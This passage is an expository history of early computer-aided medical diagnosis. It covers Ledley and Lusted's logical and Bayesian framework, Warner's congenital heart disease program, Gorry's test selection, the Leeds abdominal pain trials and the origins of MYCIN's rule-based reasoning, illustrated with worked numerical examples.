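In an invented example, patient A has pallor, a large spleen, a high white cell count and easy bruising. Patient B has the first three features and a fever. They share three of the five features found in either patient, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Patient C has pallor, a sore tongue, unusually large red cells and numb feet. A and C share only pallor out of seven features, so their similarity is 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14. A program that groups similar cases will put A with B and leave C out. A doctor would suspect leukemia in A and B and pernicious anemia in C, but the program can group them without those diagnoses. The measure sensibly ignores features that both patients lack, since any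 two people lack thousands of the same symptoms.

Greene and Lea report that the IBM 704 sorted symptoms and signs into clusters, and that the resulting diagnoses largely matched those in textbooks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because doctors had decided which findings to record, and they record a large spleen or the size of the red cells because these help to tell the known blood diseases apart. Data chosen this way tend to cluster into those same diseases. Greene and Lea also note that blood diseases were relatively easy to set out as a logical tree.

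Davis and his colleagues expected machines to revise their own tables of diseases as new cases came in, perhaps more accurately than doctors could. By 1969 the Cornell team had conceded that it could promise at most a procedure for blood diseases that agreed with the existing textbooks. Even if a machine had found a correct new cluster of cases, somebody would still have had to follow the patients to learn its cause, prognosis and treatment. Medical programs that learned mainly from data became important only much later.

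### The logic of ruling out diseases

Brodman and Davis could show that their numbers gave plausible results, but could not justify their way of combining symptoms over others. Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, and Lusted, a radiologist, had been working on this question since 1957. Their paper *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959) divided a doctor's reasoning into parts that mathematicians already understood. They used symbolic logic to find the possible diagnoses, probability theory to rank them, and value theory, the study of choices among outcomes of different worth, to choose the treatment.

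Few doctors in 1959 knew any of this mathematics. Ledley and Lusted's article taught it using an imaginary branch of medicine with only two symptoms and two diseases. Fieschi and Gouvernet praised how well the article taught the mathematics 40 years later, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*.

They wrote the logical problem as:

E → (G → f)

Here E is medical knowledge, G is what the doctor has observed in the patient, and f is the diagnosis. The arrow means "if ... then", so the formula says that if medical knowledge is correct, a patient with these findings has this diagnosis. The doctor knows E and G and has to work out f. A vague f such as "the patient has some disease or none" would always make the formula true, so the useful answer is the narrowest f that makes it true.

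In the example, medical knowledge consists of four statements:

- A patient with disease 2 must have symptom 1.
- A patient with disease 1 but not disease 2 must have symptom 2.
- A patient with disease 2 but not disease 1 cannot have symptom 2.
- A patient with either symptom must have at least one of the diseases.

Each symptom and each disease is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The fourth statement removes the three in which a patient has symptoms but no disease. The second removes two of the four combinations with disease 1 alone. The first and third together leave only one of the four with disease 2 alone, and the first removes two of the four with both diseases. Six combinations remain:

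| Diseases | Possible symptoms |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| Disease 1 only | Symptom 2 only, or both symptoms |
| Disease 2 only | Symptom 1 only |
| Both diseases | Symptom 1 only, or both symptoms |

To diagnose a patient, a physician reads the table from right to left. Symptom 2 appears by itself in one row, so a patient with only that symptom must have disease 1 alone. Symptom 1 appears by itself in two rows. A patient with only that symptom certainly has disease 2, but logic cannot determine whether the patient also has disease 1.

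The table is the same for every patient, so a computer could store it once and search it each time. Ledley and Lusted thought this valuable because they believed most diagnostic errors happen when a doctor fails to think of a disease. A computer that searches the whole table can't overlook any disease listed there. Fieschi and Gouvernet stress that the knowledge has to be complete, however, because the computer can't find a disease that nobody has entered. The Duke program's failure on influenza and pneumonia shows how hard it was to make the knowledge complete.

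The logical step has other difficulties. A disease seldom makes a finding certain or impossible. Most patients with pneumonia have a fever, but some don't, and a program that excludes only what is strictly impossible will exclude very little. If the statements are stricter than the facts, one overlooked sign can rule out the correct diagnosis. Many findings, such as blood pressure, are also a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose the cutoff between "absent" and "present".

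### From possible diagnoses to probable ones

Ledley and Lusted used probability for cases in which logic left more than one possible diagnosis. They supposed that of every 1,000 patients, 910 have neither disease, 50 have only disease 1, 25 have only disease 2 and 15 have both. These proportions are the prior probabilities. For a new patient who has symptom 1 but not symptom 2, two diagnoses remain possible, and the task is to calculate how likely each one is.

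It is easiest to count how many of the 1,000 patients would look like this one:

| Diseases | Patients per 1,000 | Share with symptom 1 only | Number with symptom 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 910 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease 1 only | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease 2 only | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Both diseases | 15 | 2/3 | 10 |

Thirty-five patients have symptom 1 only. Of these, 25 have disease 2 alone, so the probability of that diagnosis is 25/35, or 5/7. The other ten have both diseases, which gives a probability of 10/35, or 2/7. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

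P(disease 2 only | symptom 1 only) = 0.025 × 1 ÷ (0.025 × 1 + 0.015 × 2/3) = 0.025 ÷ 0.035 = 5/7

The zeros and the 1 in the third column follow from the four logical statements, and only the 2/3 has to come from experience. The logical step reduces the work in the probability step because nobody needs to collect figures for combinations that cannot occur.

The calculation treats "symptom 1 without symptom 2" as a single finding and uses the frequency of that whole pattern in each group of patients, so it doesn't assume that symptoms are conditionally independent. It also allows a patient to have two diseases at once, which the usual form of the calculation in later programs did not. Both features are improvements in principle, but outside a toy example they require far too much data. Ten diseases alone have 1,024 possible combinations, each with its own prior probability. Fieschi and Gouvernet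 say that the model works easily only when the patient has a single illness, which is a fair description of what anyone could carry out.

Fieschi and Gouvernet think the most important limitation is Ledley and Lusted's assumption that the doctor has all the findings before the reasoning starts. In practice, a doctor forms an idea, asks a question or orders a test to check it, and then thinks again. Fieschi and Gouvernet attribute this assumption partly to batch processing, which ruled out asking for one finding after another.

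### Choosing the treatment

A doctor with this patient doesn't have to decide which diagnosis is correct. She has to decide what to do. Ledley and Lusted supposed that there are two treatments, with these cure rates:

| | Disease 2 only | Both diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 100% |

The expected cure rate of a treatment is its cure rate for each diagnosis multiplied by the probability of that diagnosis, added together:

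Treatment 1: 5/7 × 9/10 + 2/7 × 3/10 = 45/70 + 6/70 = 51/70, or about 73%

Treatment 2: 5/7 × 1/10 + 2/7 × 1 = 5/70 + 20/70 = 25/70, or about 36%

Treatment 1 is clearly better. It remains better as long as the probability of disease 2 alone is above 7/15, or about 47 percent, so the doctor would still choose correctly even if her estimate of 71 percent were well above the true value.

In this example, the best treatment also suits the more likely diagnosis, but that isn't always the case. If treatment 2 cured 70 percent of patients with disease 2 alone instead of 10 percent, its expected cure rate would be 55/70. Treatment 2 would then be the better choice, even though treatment 1 would still be better for the more likely diagnosis. This partly answers the reviewer who worried about flat feet and tuberculosis, because a program that accounts for the consequences of each mistake doesn't have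 to treat all mistakes alike.

Ledley and Lusted also considered a doctor who has no idea how likely the two diagnoses are. They borrowed a method from game theory, the mathematics of choosing against an opponent, and looked for the choice with the best guaranteed result. Treatment 1 guarantees only a 30 percent cure rate, and treatment 2 only 10 percent. But the doctor can do better by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing by lot in fixed proportions. Suppose that she gives treatment 1 to 60 percent of such patients and treatment 2 to the other 40 percent:

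- If they all have disease 2 only, she cures 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.
- If they all have both diseases, she cures 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 100% = 58%.

She can expect to cure 58 percent whatever the truth is. Any other proportions would lower one of the two figures, so 58 percent is the highest expected cure rate she can guarantee.

The mathematics is correct, but many doctors seem unlikely to take this advice. The method protects against an opponent who always picks the worst case, and a patient's disease isn't chosen that way. A doctor who knows the probabilities but still mixes treatments would cure 58 percent of patients instead of 73 percent. Most doctors also know at least roughly which diseases are common, and in this example that is enough. Fieschi and Gouvernet trace many later systems, especially those that use decision trees (diagrams of the possible choices and their outcomes), to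 the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value.

### What the doctor still had to judge

The treatment table counts only cures. Treatments also cause pain, cost money and sometimes leave a patient disabled, and two patients may feel differently about the same risk. Ledley and Lusted left it to the doctor to decide how much each outcome was worth, a decision that could involve moral, social and economic questions about the patient and the family. The doctor also had to take the history and decide whether a sign was really there. Ledley and Lusted didn't expect computers to take over the doctor's work, and thought it might become harder because doctors would also have to learn these methods.

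It is less clear whether Ledley and Lusted had described how doctors actually think. They wrote in their article's subtitle that it would help readers understand "how physicians reason", but a worked example with two imaginary diseases is no evidence that doctors reason this way. Taylor of IBM, commenting on a paper of Ledley's in 1960, thought this didn't matter. He saw no more reason to make the machine work like a brain than "to construct a car with legs" (quoted by Greene and Lea). Others thought it mattered a great deal. In 1977 the Yale doctor Alvan Feinstein wrote that the use of Bayes' theorem did not resemble "even a weird parody of clinical reasoning" (quoted by Cook). Ledley and Lusted's argument is more convincing as an account of what follows from the evidence than as a description of how doctors think. That is enough for a program that only has to get the right answer, but a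 doctor who is supposed to check the answer may find the steps hard to follow.

### Missing figures and changing priors

Hardly anyone had the numbers the method required. Textbooks listed the symptoms of each disease but described their frequency with words such as "often" instead of probabilities. Greene and Lea describe how Vladimir Zworykin's team searched the medical literature for data to put into a diagnostic system and grew exasperated, because researchers had reported their cases according to their own preferences and biases. Experts also disagreed about diagnoses, so it was hard to judge whether a computer was right.

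Ledley and Lusted proposed to estimate the probabilities from past patients whose diagnoses were known, much as Brodman's group had done. This method requires many patients. In their own example, only 15 of 1,000 records belong to patients with both diseases, and the crucial figure of 2/3 comes from those 15. If three of them had shown different symptoms, the estimate could have been 7/15 or 13/15. With rarer diseases and more symptoms, a hospital would need many thousands of computer-readable records.

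They also expected that a disease would produce each symptom at a fairly stable rate, since this depends on what the disease does to the body. One set of these figures could therefore serve doctors everywhere. But the prior probabilities depend on who comes to a particular clinic, where it is and what season it is, so each doctor would need his own set and would have to keep it up to date.

In their example, the better choice of treatment can change from one clinic to another. Suppose that at a second clinic, only 5 of every 1,000 patients have disease 2 alone and 30 have both diseases, with everything else the same. (These two figures are invented.) Then 5 + 20 = 25 patients have symptom 1 only, and the probability of disease 2 alone is 5/25, or 20 percent, instead of 71 percent. The expected cure rate of treatment 1 falls to 42 percent, and that of treatment 2 rises to 82 percent. Two doctors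 with the same medical knowledge could therefore be right to give different treatments to patients with the same symptoms.

The other half of their claim, that symptom frequencies are the same everywhere, is more doubtful. A specialist hospital tends to get the severe cases, which show more of the symptoms. In the psychiatric studies that Rogers and colleagues describe, statistical programs lost accuracy when applied to a new population, and the researchers in one study warned that the patterns of illness themselves may differ between populations. A clinic that borrowed a program might therefore have to collect its own symptom frequencies as well as its own priors, which would remove much of the benefit of borrowing it.

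## How well did Bayes' theorem diagnose real patients?

Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City was one of the first to collect the figures that Ledley and Lusted's method required. The group chose congenital heart disease (heart defects present at birth), whose signs are fairly objective. Doctors usually learn the true diagnosis later through catheterization (passing a tube into the heart), surgery or autopsy, so Warner could check the program's answers.

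### Warner's table of diseases and symptoms

In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues published a table of 33 diagnoses and 50 symptoms in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. One diagnosis was "normal", because a tenth of the patients sent to the laboratory had healthy hearts. The symptoms included age, heart murmurs and electrocardiogram findings. Each entry gave the proportion of patients with a given disease who had a given symptom, and a separate column gave the prior probability of each disease among the laboratory's patients. The group took its figures from published studies and 1,035 of its own patients. For some rare defects it had too few cases, so it estimated the figures from the defect's effects on the circulation.

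Consider a patient between 1 and 20 years old who squats to relieve breathlessness and has severe cyanosis, a blue color caused by too little oxygen in the blood. The table has these figures for four of the diseases:

| Disease | Prior | Age 1–20 | Severe cyanosis | Squatting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetralogy of Fallot (one of two types) | 0.063 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00416 |
| Pulmonary atresia | 0.014 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00091 |
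| Tricuspid atresia | 0.018 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00056 |
| Transposed great vessels | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00019 |

The program multiplied the figures in each row and divided each product by the sum of the products for all the diseases. If these four were the only possibilities, the ranked list would be tetralogy of Fallot (71 percent), pulmonary atresia (16 percent), tricuspid atresia (10 percent) and transposed vessels (3 percent). Pulmonary atresia fits the cyanosis and the squatting best, but it is rare, and 90 percent of patients with it are under a year old.

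More findings can reverse the order. Toronto, Veasy and Warner, in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963), described a real patient with these three findings and six others, including fainting and a murmur. The program gave pulmonary atresia a probability of 96 percent, and later tests confirmed the diagnosis.

Warner's group first used only the symptoms a patient had, then added the absent ones. If 40 percent of patients with a disease squat, the program multiplies that disease's likelihood by 0.6 for a patient who doesn't. One man had a narrowed path from the heart to the lungs. Using only the symptoms he had, the program gave tetralogy of Fallot a probability of 61 percent and the narrowing by itself 18 percent. Counting the absent symptoms changed these figures to 11 and 83 percent, and surgery confirmed the narrowing. The 83 percent would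 have been 97 if the man had not complained of breathlessness when lying down. Because one complaint could matter so much, Warner and colleagues wanted to keep only the most objective symptoms. They suspected that five of the vaguer ones, such as tiring easily, did as much harm as good.

Some symptoms exclude one another. A patient could have only one of the table's four forms of cyanosis, for example. If a patient had severe cyanosis, the program used the figure for that form and ignored the other three, because their absence added no information. If a patient had no cyanosis, the program subtracted the sum of the four frequencies from 1. For transposed vessels this gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.05. Treating the four forms as independent would give 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.27, overstating the probability of normal color in these patients more than fivefold.

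In the first 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was correct at least as often as those of three experienced heart specialists. Warner and colleagues argued that any such trial tested only the figures in the table, since the equation followed from the definition of probability. Bayes' theorem does follow from that definition, but their version also assumed that the symptoms were conditionally independent, which could be wrong even if every figure in the table were accurate.

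### Comparisons with heart specialists

In the 1963 trial, three doctors examined 74 patients and made 202 sets of observations. Each doctor filled in the symptom list and gave his own diagnoses with probabilities, and the program then worked from the same list. A diagnosis counted as listed if it received a probability of at least 1 percent, a generous standard.

| Doctor | Doctor listed the correct diagnosis | Program listed it | Doctor's average probability for it | Program's average probability for it |
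|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's heart specialist | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Third-year resident | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |
| All observations | 88% | 90% | 61% | 62% |

Given the resident's own findings, the program listed the correct diagnosis more often than he did, so it helped with his reasoning. But it could not correct errors in those findings. The average probability it assigned to the correct diagnosis fell from 73 percent with the specialist's observations to 50 percent with the resident's.

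The priors also changed within a single laboratory. The table listed 10 percent of hearts as normal, but 32 percent were normal in the 128 observations that Toronto and colleagues analyzed for this comparison. They revised the table using about 637 cases, dropped most of the subjective symptoms and added X-ray findings. A year later, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) suggested in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* that the doctors had improved too, partly because they prepared data for the computer and then saw its list of diagnoses.

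*Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Reale, Maccacaro and colleagues, 1968) reported a much larger study, covering 1,184 patients, 94 malformations and 46 symptoms. The program was correct in 81.8 percent of cases, and the doctor who examined the patient in 73.2 percent. For malformations with at least 12 cases, their scores were close, at 84.8 and 81.4 percent. For the rarer ones, the program scored 68.7 percent and the doctor 36.9. These percentages imply that the rarer malformations accounted for about 217 patients, less than a fifth of the total, but about two-thirds of the program's advantage.

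This makes sense because a doctor may see a rare defect only once every few years, while a computer can retrieve the figures for it as easily as those for a common one. But the advantage would be smaller than it appeared if the program's figures for rare defects came from the same few patients.

### Gorry and Barnett choose the next test

Warner's program needed a completed symptom list to start. Anthony Gorry wrote a program that began with a few findings and prompted the user for more. Gorry (1967) described it in his MIT thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, and published an account with Octo Barnett the following year. The program ran on MIT's time-sharing system, which let it receive an answer before selecting the next question.

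The program needed a cost for each test and a cost for each possible mistake. Gorry gave the example that mistaking pneumonia for a cold is much worse than the reverse. Suppose the first mistake costs 100 units and the other 20, and that a patient has a 70 percent chance of a cold and a 30 percent chance of pneumonia. (These figures are invented.) The calculation then runs as follows:

1. If the doctor decides now, diagnosing a cold has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and diagnosing pneumonia has one of 0.7 × 20 = 14. Pneumonia is the better choice, although a cold is more likely.
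2. A test is available that is positive in 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 20 percent of those with a cold. After a positive result the doctor would diagnose pneumonia, and after a negative one a cold.
3. The doctor would then wrongly diagnose pneumonia in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent of such patients and wrongly diagnose a cold in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent. The expected loss is 0.14 × 20 + 0.03 × 100 = 5.8.
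4. The test reduces the expected loss by 14 − 5.8 = 8.2 units. If it costs 3 units, it is worth doing. If it costs 9, the doctor should stop and diagnose pneumonia.

Gorry's program made this comparison for each relevant test, requested the best one and updated the probabilities with the result. It repeated these steps until no remaining test was worth its cost. To limit computation, it usually looked only one test ahead, so it could miss pairs of tests that were useful only together.

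Gorry tried the program on 12 real cases of bone tumor, using a table of nine tumor types from Gwilym Lodwick's group in Missouri. Given the results of all the tests, about 30 per patient, the program agreed with the pathologist in ten cases. When it chose its own tests after an initial set, it reached the same 12 decisions with about 17 tests per patient. Gorry admitted that the saving meant little here, because nearly all the findings came from an X-ray the patient had already had. The saving would matter more where each test was a separate procedure.

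Gorry also ran nine heart cases that Warner supplied, using Warner's revised table. With all the findings, his program gave the same probabilities as Warner's, but both programs put the confirmed diagnosis first in only three of the nine cases. Nine cases are too few to compare with the larger trials, and they may have been unusually hard. In one case, stopping the tests early lowered the probability of the correct diagnosis, transposed vessels, from 20 percent with all the findings to less than 1 percent.

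A program's diagnosis could depend mostly on how bad each mistake was judged to be. In one experiment, Gorry treated missing one type of tumor as a hundred times worse than missing any other. The program then diagnosed that tumor in all seven simulated patients, including one for whom it calculated a probability of about 1 percent. This is the right decision if the weights given to the mistakes are right, but somebody has to choose them. Most programs treated all mistakes as equally bad, which Gorry and others complained about in 1973, according to Rogers and colleagues.

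### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Tim de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds chose a problem that surgeons faced almost every day. When a patient arrived with severe abdominal pain, the surgeon had to decide quickly whether to operate. The cause could be appendicitis, a perforated ulcer or an inflamed gallbladder, but in about half of the Leeds patients nobody found a cause that needed surgery. The group's program used Bayes' theorem to choose among seven categories, including "non-specific abdominal pain" for these cases.

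The group tested the program on 304 patients between January and December 1971. In a later commentary, Hasman describes the trial as a controlled comparison made while the patients were under treatment. The researchers entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded when he first saw the patient. They did not show the surgical team the program's answer, which might have influenced the team's decisions.

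| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| The most senior doctor to see each patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The senior doctors had an advantage, because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program's errors also include eight patients whose diseases were not on its list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on the findings. The program's main strength was separating appendicitis from non-specific pain. It classed six patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis, compared with 27 for the senior doctors. Surgeons performed more than twenty unnecessary operations and delayed surgery for more than eight hours in six patients who had appendicitis.

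Other programs did much worse on similar problems. Of the six studies of abdominal pain that Rogers and colleagues reviewed, the three from de Dombal's group reported accuracies between 77 and 92 percent, and the other three between 49 and 57 percent. The studies covered different kinds of pain, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. But differences in statistical method are unlikely to explain the gap, because five of the six studies used Bayes' theorem. When researchers ran several statistical methods on the same data, the results usually differed by only a few percentage points.

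### The program, the form and the feedback

The Leeds doctors themselves improved during the study. As the study grew to 552 patients, the proportion of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent. After the trial ended in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. Hasman thinks the improvement probably came from the discipline of filling in a structured form and telling doctors how well they had done.

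*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later trial meant to separate these effects. It covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British hospitals. The program now compared each patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. The first doctor to see the patient was right 45.6 percent of the time before the system arrived and 65.3 percent afterwards. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent of patients, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

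In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the system. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 percent among doctors with only the structured form, and reached 64.8 percent among those with both the form and the computer. Where doctors also received feedback on their performance, every hospital averaged at least 68 percent. The form therefore added 11 points and the computer about 8 more, and a statistical analysis also found that the two contributed about equally.

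Part of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, which had little to do with better reasoning. Before the trial, the first doctor recorded no diagnosis for 14 percent of patients, and Adams and colleagues counted each of these as an error. During the trial that figure fell to 2 percent. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so recording more diagnoses does not explain all of the improvement. Other changes at the hospitals could also have contributed, although the researchers introduced parts of the system at different times in four hospitals to allow for the effect of being watched.

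The program was correct in 68.2 percent of the 5,739 cases for which its accuracy could be checked. This was slightly better than the first doctors did with its help, but worse than the 74.2 percent that the surgical teams reached after tests and consultation, and far below the 91.8 percent achieved in 1971. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference from the early trials to the doctors being more junior. Hasman adds that different hospitals are referred different patients, which changes the prior probabilities.

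Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported even lower accuracy in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was correct in 48 to 59 percent of cases, an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, and the doctors in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His results are strong evidence against relying on the program's answer at a new hospital. They don't contradict the British trial's finding that doctors did better with the whole package, since much of that improvement came from the form.

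### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor who presses on a tender abdomen may feel the muscles tighten, which is called guarding. The patient may also feel pain when the doctor suddenly lets go, which is called rebound tenderness. Both can come from the same inflammation. Suppose that of 300 patients, 100 have appendicitis and 200 have non-specific pain, and that each sign occurs in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Suppose too that the signs always occur together. (All of these figures are invented, and the last assumption is deliberately extreme.)

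Of the patients with both signs, 80 have appendicitis and 40 have non-specific pain, so the true probability of appendicitis is 80/120, or 67 percent. A program that assumes independence multiplies by each frequency twice:

- Appendicitis: 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64
- Non-specific pain: 200 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8

The program therefore gives appendicitis a probability of 64/72, or 89 percent. For a patient with neither sign, the true probability is 11 percent, but the program gives 3 percent. The double counting makes the program too confident both when it predicts appendicitis and when it rules it out.

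The leading diagnosis is still correct in both cases, which helps to explain how programs with a doubtful assumption could score well in trials that counted only correct answers. But another finding that points the other way can change the order. Suppose the patient with both signs still has a normal appetite, which occurs in 15 percent of patients with appendicitis and 60 percent of the others, independently of the two signs. The true comparison is 80 × 0.15 = 12 for appendicitis against 40 × 0.6 = 24 for non-specific pain, so non-specific pain is twice as likely. The program compares 64 × 0.15 = 9.6 with 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 and wrongly rates appendicitis as twice as likely.

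Warner's group knew of the danger and left out clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, as a separate symptom because it occurred in the same patients as severe cyanosis. Partial overlaps are harder to find and remove. Rogers and colleagues cite 1975 work by Norusis and Jacquez, who argued that even small dependencies between symptoms substantially increase errors. False confidence is a particular problem for a program like Gorry's because it makes further tests seem less valuable, so the program can stop asking questions too soon. Researchers later developed networks that represent such dependencies directly.

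### Why researchers looked for another approach

Simple Bayesian programs worked best when the list of diseases was short, many cases had been recorded, and each patient had one correct diagnosis. Most of medicine does not meet these conditions. Warner's table needed 1,650 symptom frequencies for one group of heart diseases, and a table of 500 diseases and 1,000 findings would need half a million. Many of those figures did not exist, and for rare diseases nobody could collect them quickly.

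Specialists could estimate the missing figures instead, but this had mixed results. Rogers and colleagues describe a 1972 comparison by the Leeds group in which the program was correct in 91.1 percent of cases with figures from patient records and 82.2 percent with doctors' estimates. Another study found that estimates worked as well as records and cost less. The Leeds result was also a warning for anyone who planned to build programs on specialists' knowledge, since specialists could misjudge how often things happen.

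The method also had difficulty with patients who had several diseases. The usual calculation divides 100 percent among the diseases on the list, so evidence for one automatically counts against the rest. But for an elderly patient with heart failure, diabetes and an infection, no single disease is the correct diagnosis. Warner's group gave some common combinations their own rows, such as a hole between the heart's upper chambers together with a narrowed path to the lungs, but 32 diseases can form 496 pairs.

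Doctors also found the answers hard to judge. Hasman argues that a doctor can take responsibility for acting on a program's advice only if he knows how the program reached it. He cannot tell from a figure of 89 percent whether the program has counted one inflammation twice. This problem was avoidable. David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones later built a program for indigestion that gave each finding a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Because these weights add up, a doctor could see which findings had raised or lowered the probability of a disease. But the weights showed only how much a finding counted, not the medical reason for it.

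In his 1970 article *Medicine and the Computer*, William Schwartz, a doctor at Tufts University who knew Gorry and Barnett's work, set a goal far more ambitious than a program that chose among seven causes of abdominal pain. Kulikowski quotes his prediction that computers would have their main effect by augmenting and sometimes "largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". Schwartz also expected psychological, organizational, legal and economic problems.

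Gorry's aims changed over these years. In his thesis he wrote that a diagnostic program should be judged by its results and did not have to resemble an expert's way of working. By 1976 he, Schwartz and others had written a paper on simulating how doctors think. Kulikowski wrote his dissertation on statistical methods for diagnosing thyroid disease before he joined Rutgers. He recalls that probabilistic reasoning was hard to explain, so he and his student Sholom Weiss looked for a way to represent the causes of disease instead.

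## How did MYCIN reach its advice?

Like Kulikowski, MYCIN's builders wanted a program whose reasoning a doctor could follow. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) call this perhaps their main reason for not relying entirely on statistics. Their program applied rules that infectious disease specialists had stated, and a doctor could ask to see the rule behind any question it asked. The project had begun as a plan to check prescriptions automatically, similar to HELP's pharmacy alerts.

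### From checking prescriptions to giving consultations

Stanley Cohen, head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, was working on MEDIPHOR, a system that warned of dangerous drug combinations. He had recruited Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had just discovered artificial intelligence (AI) in a computer science course. After six months on MEDIPHOR, they began to discuss a program that would check antibiotic prescriptions in the same way. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the group's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. According to its *Preface*, MYCIN began in the spring of 1972.

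These prescriptions were worth checking. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study of 1,035 patients admitted to a community hospital, 340 of whom received antibiotics or similar drugs. A panel of doctors and pharmacists judged 13 percent of the treatments rational and 66 percent clearly irrational. Of the 112 irrationally treated patients who needed such a drug, 62.5 percent got the wrong one for their condition.

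The program would have needed data from three Stanford computers, which served the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. It would also have needed far more medical knowledge than MEDIPHOR, because the right antibiotic depends on both the infection and the patient. The group realized that a program able to recognize bad choices would need the expertise to make good ones. Such a program could just as well advise a doctor at a terminal, and if the doctor typed in the data, nobody had to link the three computers. MYCIN therefore became a standalone system partly for convenience.

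Cohen persuaded the head of Stanford's infectious disease division to lend the project a specialist, Stanton Axline. Cohen and Axline supplied the early medical knowledge. Cohen strongly believed that the program should recommend treatment as well as make a diagnosis. Buchanan contributed ideas from AI research. Shortliffe combined the medical knowledge and the AI ideas in a working program, the subject of his 1974 doctoral thesis. He worked fast enough to show Cohen and Axline the effects of the rules they had stated at each meeting, which kept them interested. Axline suggested the name MYCIN, from the ending of drug names such as erythromycin.

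Buchanan's ideas came largely from DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum had started in the mid-1960s. It worked out the structure of an unknown organic compound from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a sample into fragments with high-energy electrons. DENDRAL's builders had found that detailed knowledge of chemistry helped more than general problem-solving methods, and that production rules were a good way to store that knowledge.

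MYCIN could not reason the way DENDRAL did, however. DENDRAL generated possible structures and then used its rules to test them, and the mass spectrum narrowed the possibilities from the start. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, no single finding narrows the possibilities this way for an infection, so MYCIN had to gather evidence piece by piece. Most of its rules also gave only partial support for a conclusion, while DENDRAL's gave definite answers. MYCIN therefore usually had to try every rule relevant to a question instead of stopping at the first one that succeeded.

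The group first tried to represent medical knowledge as a semantic network, a set of concepts joined by labeled links, before turning to rules. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that Shortliffe took his model from SCHOLAR, a program that stored facts about South American geography in such a network and taught them through a dialogue. But knowledge about infections had no clear hierarchy, and the group struggled to turn even a page or two of a medical textbook into a network. Asking Cohen and Axline to explain everything they knew was useless too. When the two doctors discussed a difficult patient and had to justify a decision, however, they produced small pieces of knowledge that the group could write down as separate rules. The doctors could then easily read and correct these rules.

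### What a rule contained

In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, William van Melle gives Rule 36 as a typical example. In plain English, it is:

> If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The Gram stain is a dye test that separates most bacteria into two groups. Anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN used to represent how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion. The specialist who supplied a rule also chose its number.

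MYCIN stored each fact about a case as an object, an attribute and a value, together with a certainty factor. For example, the identity of an organism might be *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.73 and *Klebsiella* with a certainty factor of 0.25. The organism can't be both, but a doctor who has to start treatment before the laboratory has identified it may need a drug that works against either.

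Other rules dealt with treatment. One excluded cephalothin and four other drugs for patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975, when it dealt mainly with bacterial infections of the blood. By 1978, after the group added meningitis, it had about 500.

The group wrote the rules in LISP, a programming language that makes little distinction between programs and data. MYCIN could therefore run a rule as code, search it for the facts it used, or translate it into English by filling in templates. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, admits that the resulting English was somewhat stilted, but a doctor could read it.

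### Backward chaining from a single rule

In every consultation, MYCIN tried to apply one rule, number 92, which Shortliffe calls the goal rule. It required that at least one organism needed treatment and that the program had considered organisms that could be present but had not grown in any current culture. If both conditions held, the program listed the drugs that might work and chose the best. Otherwise, it reported that the patient needed no treatment.

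At the start, MYCIN had no facts with which to settle either condition, so it worked backwards:

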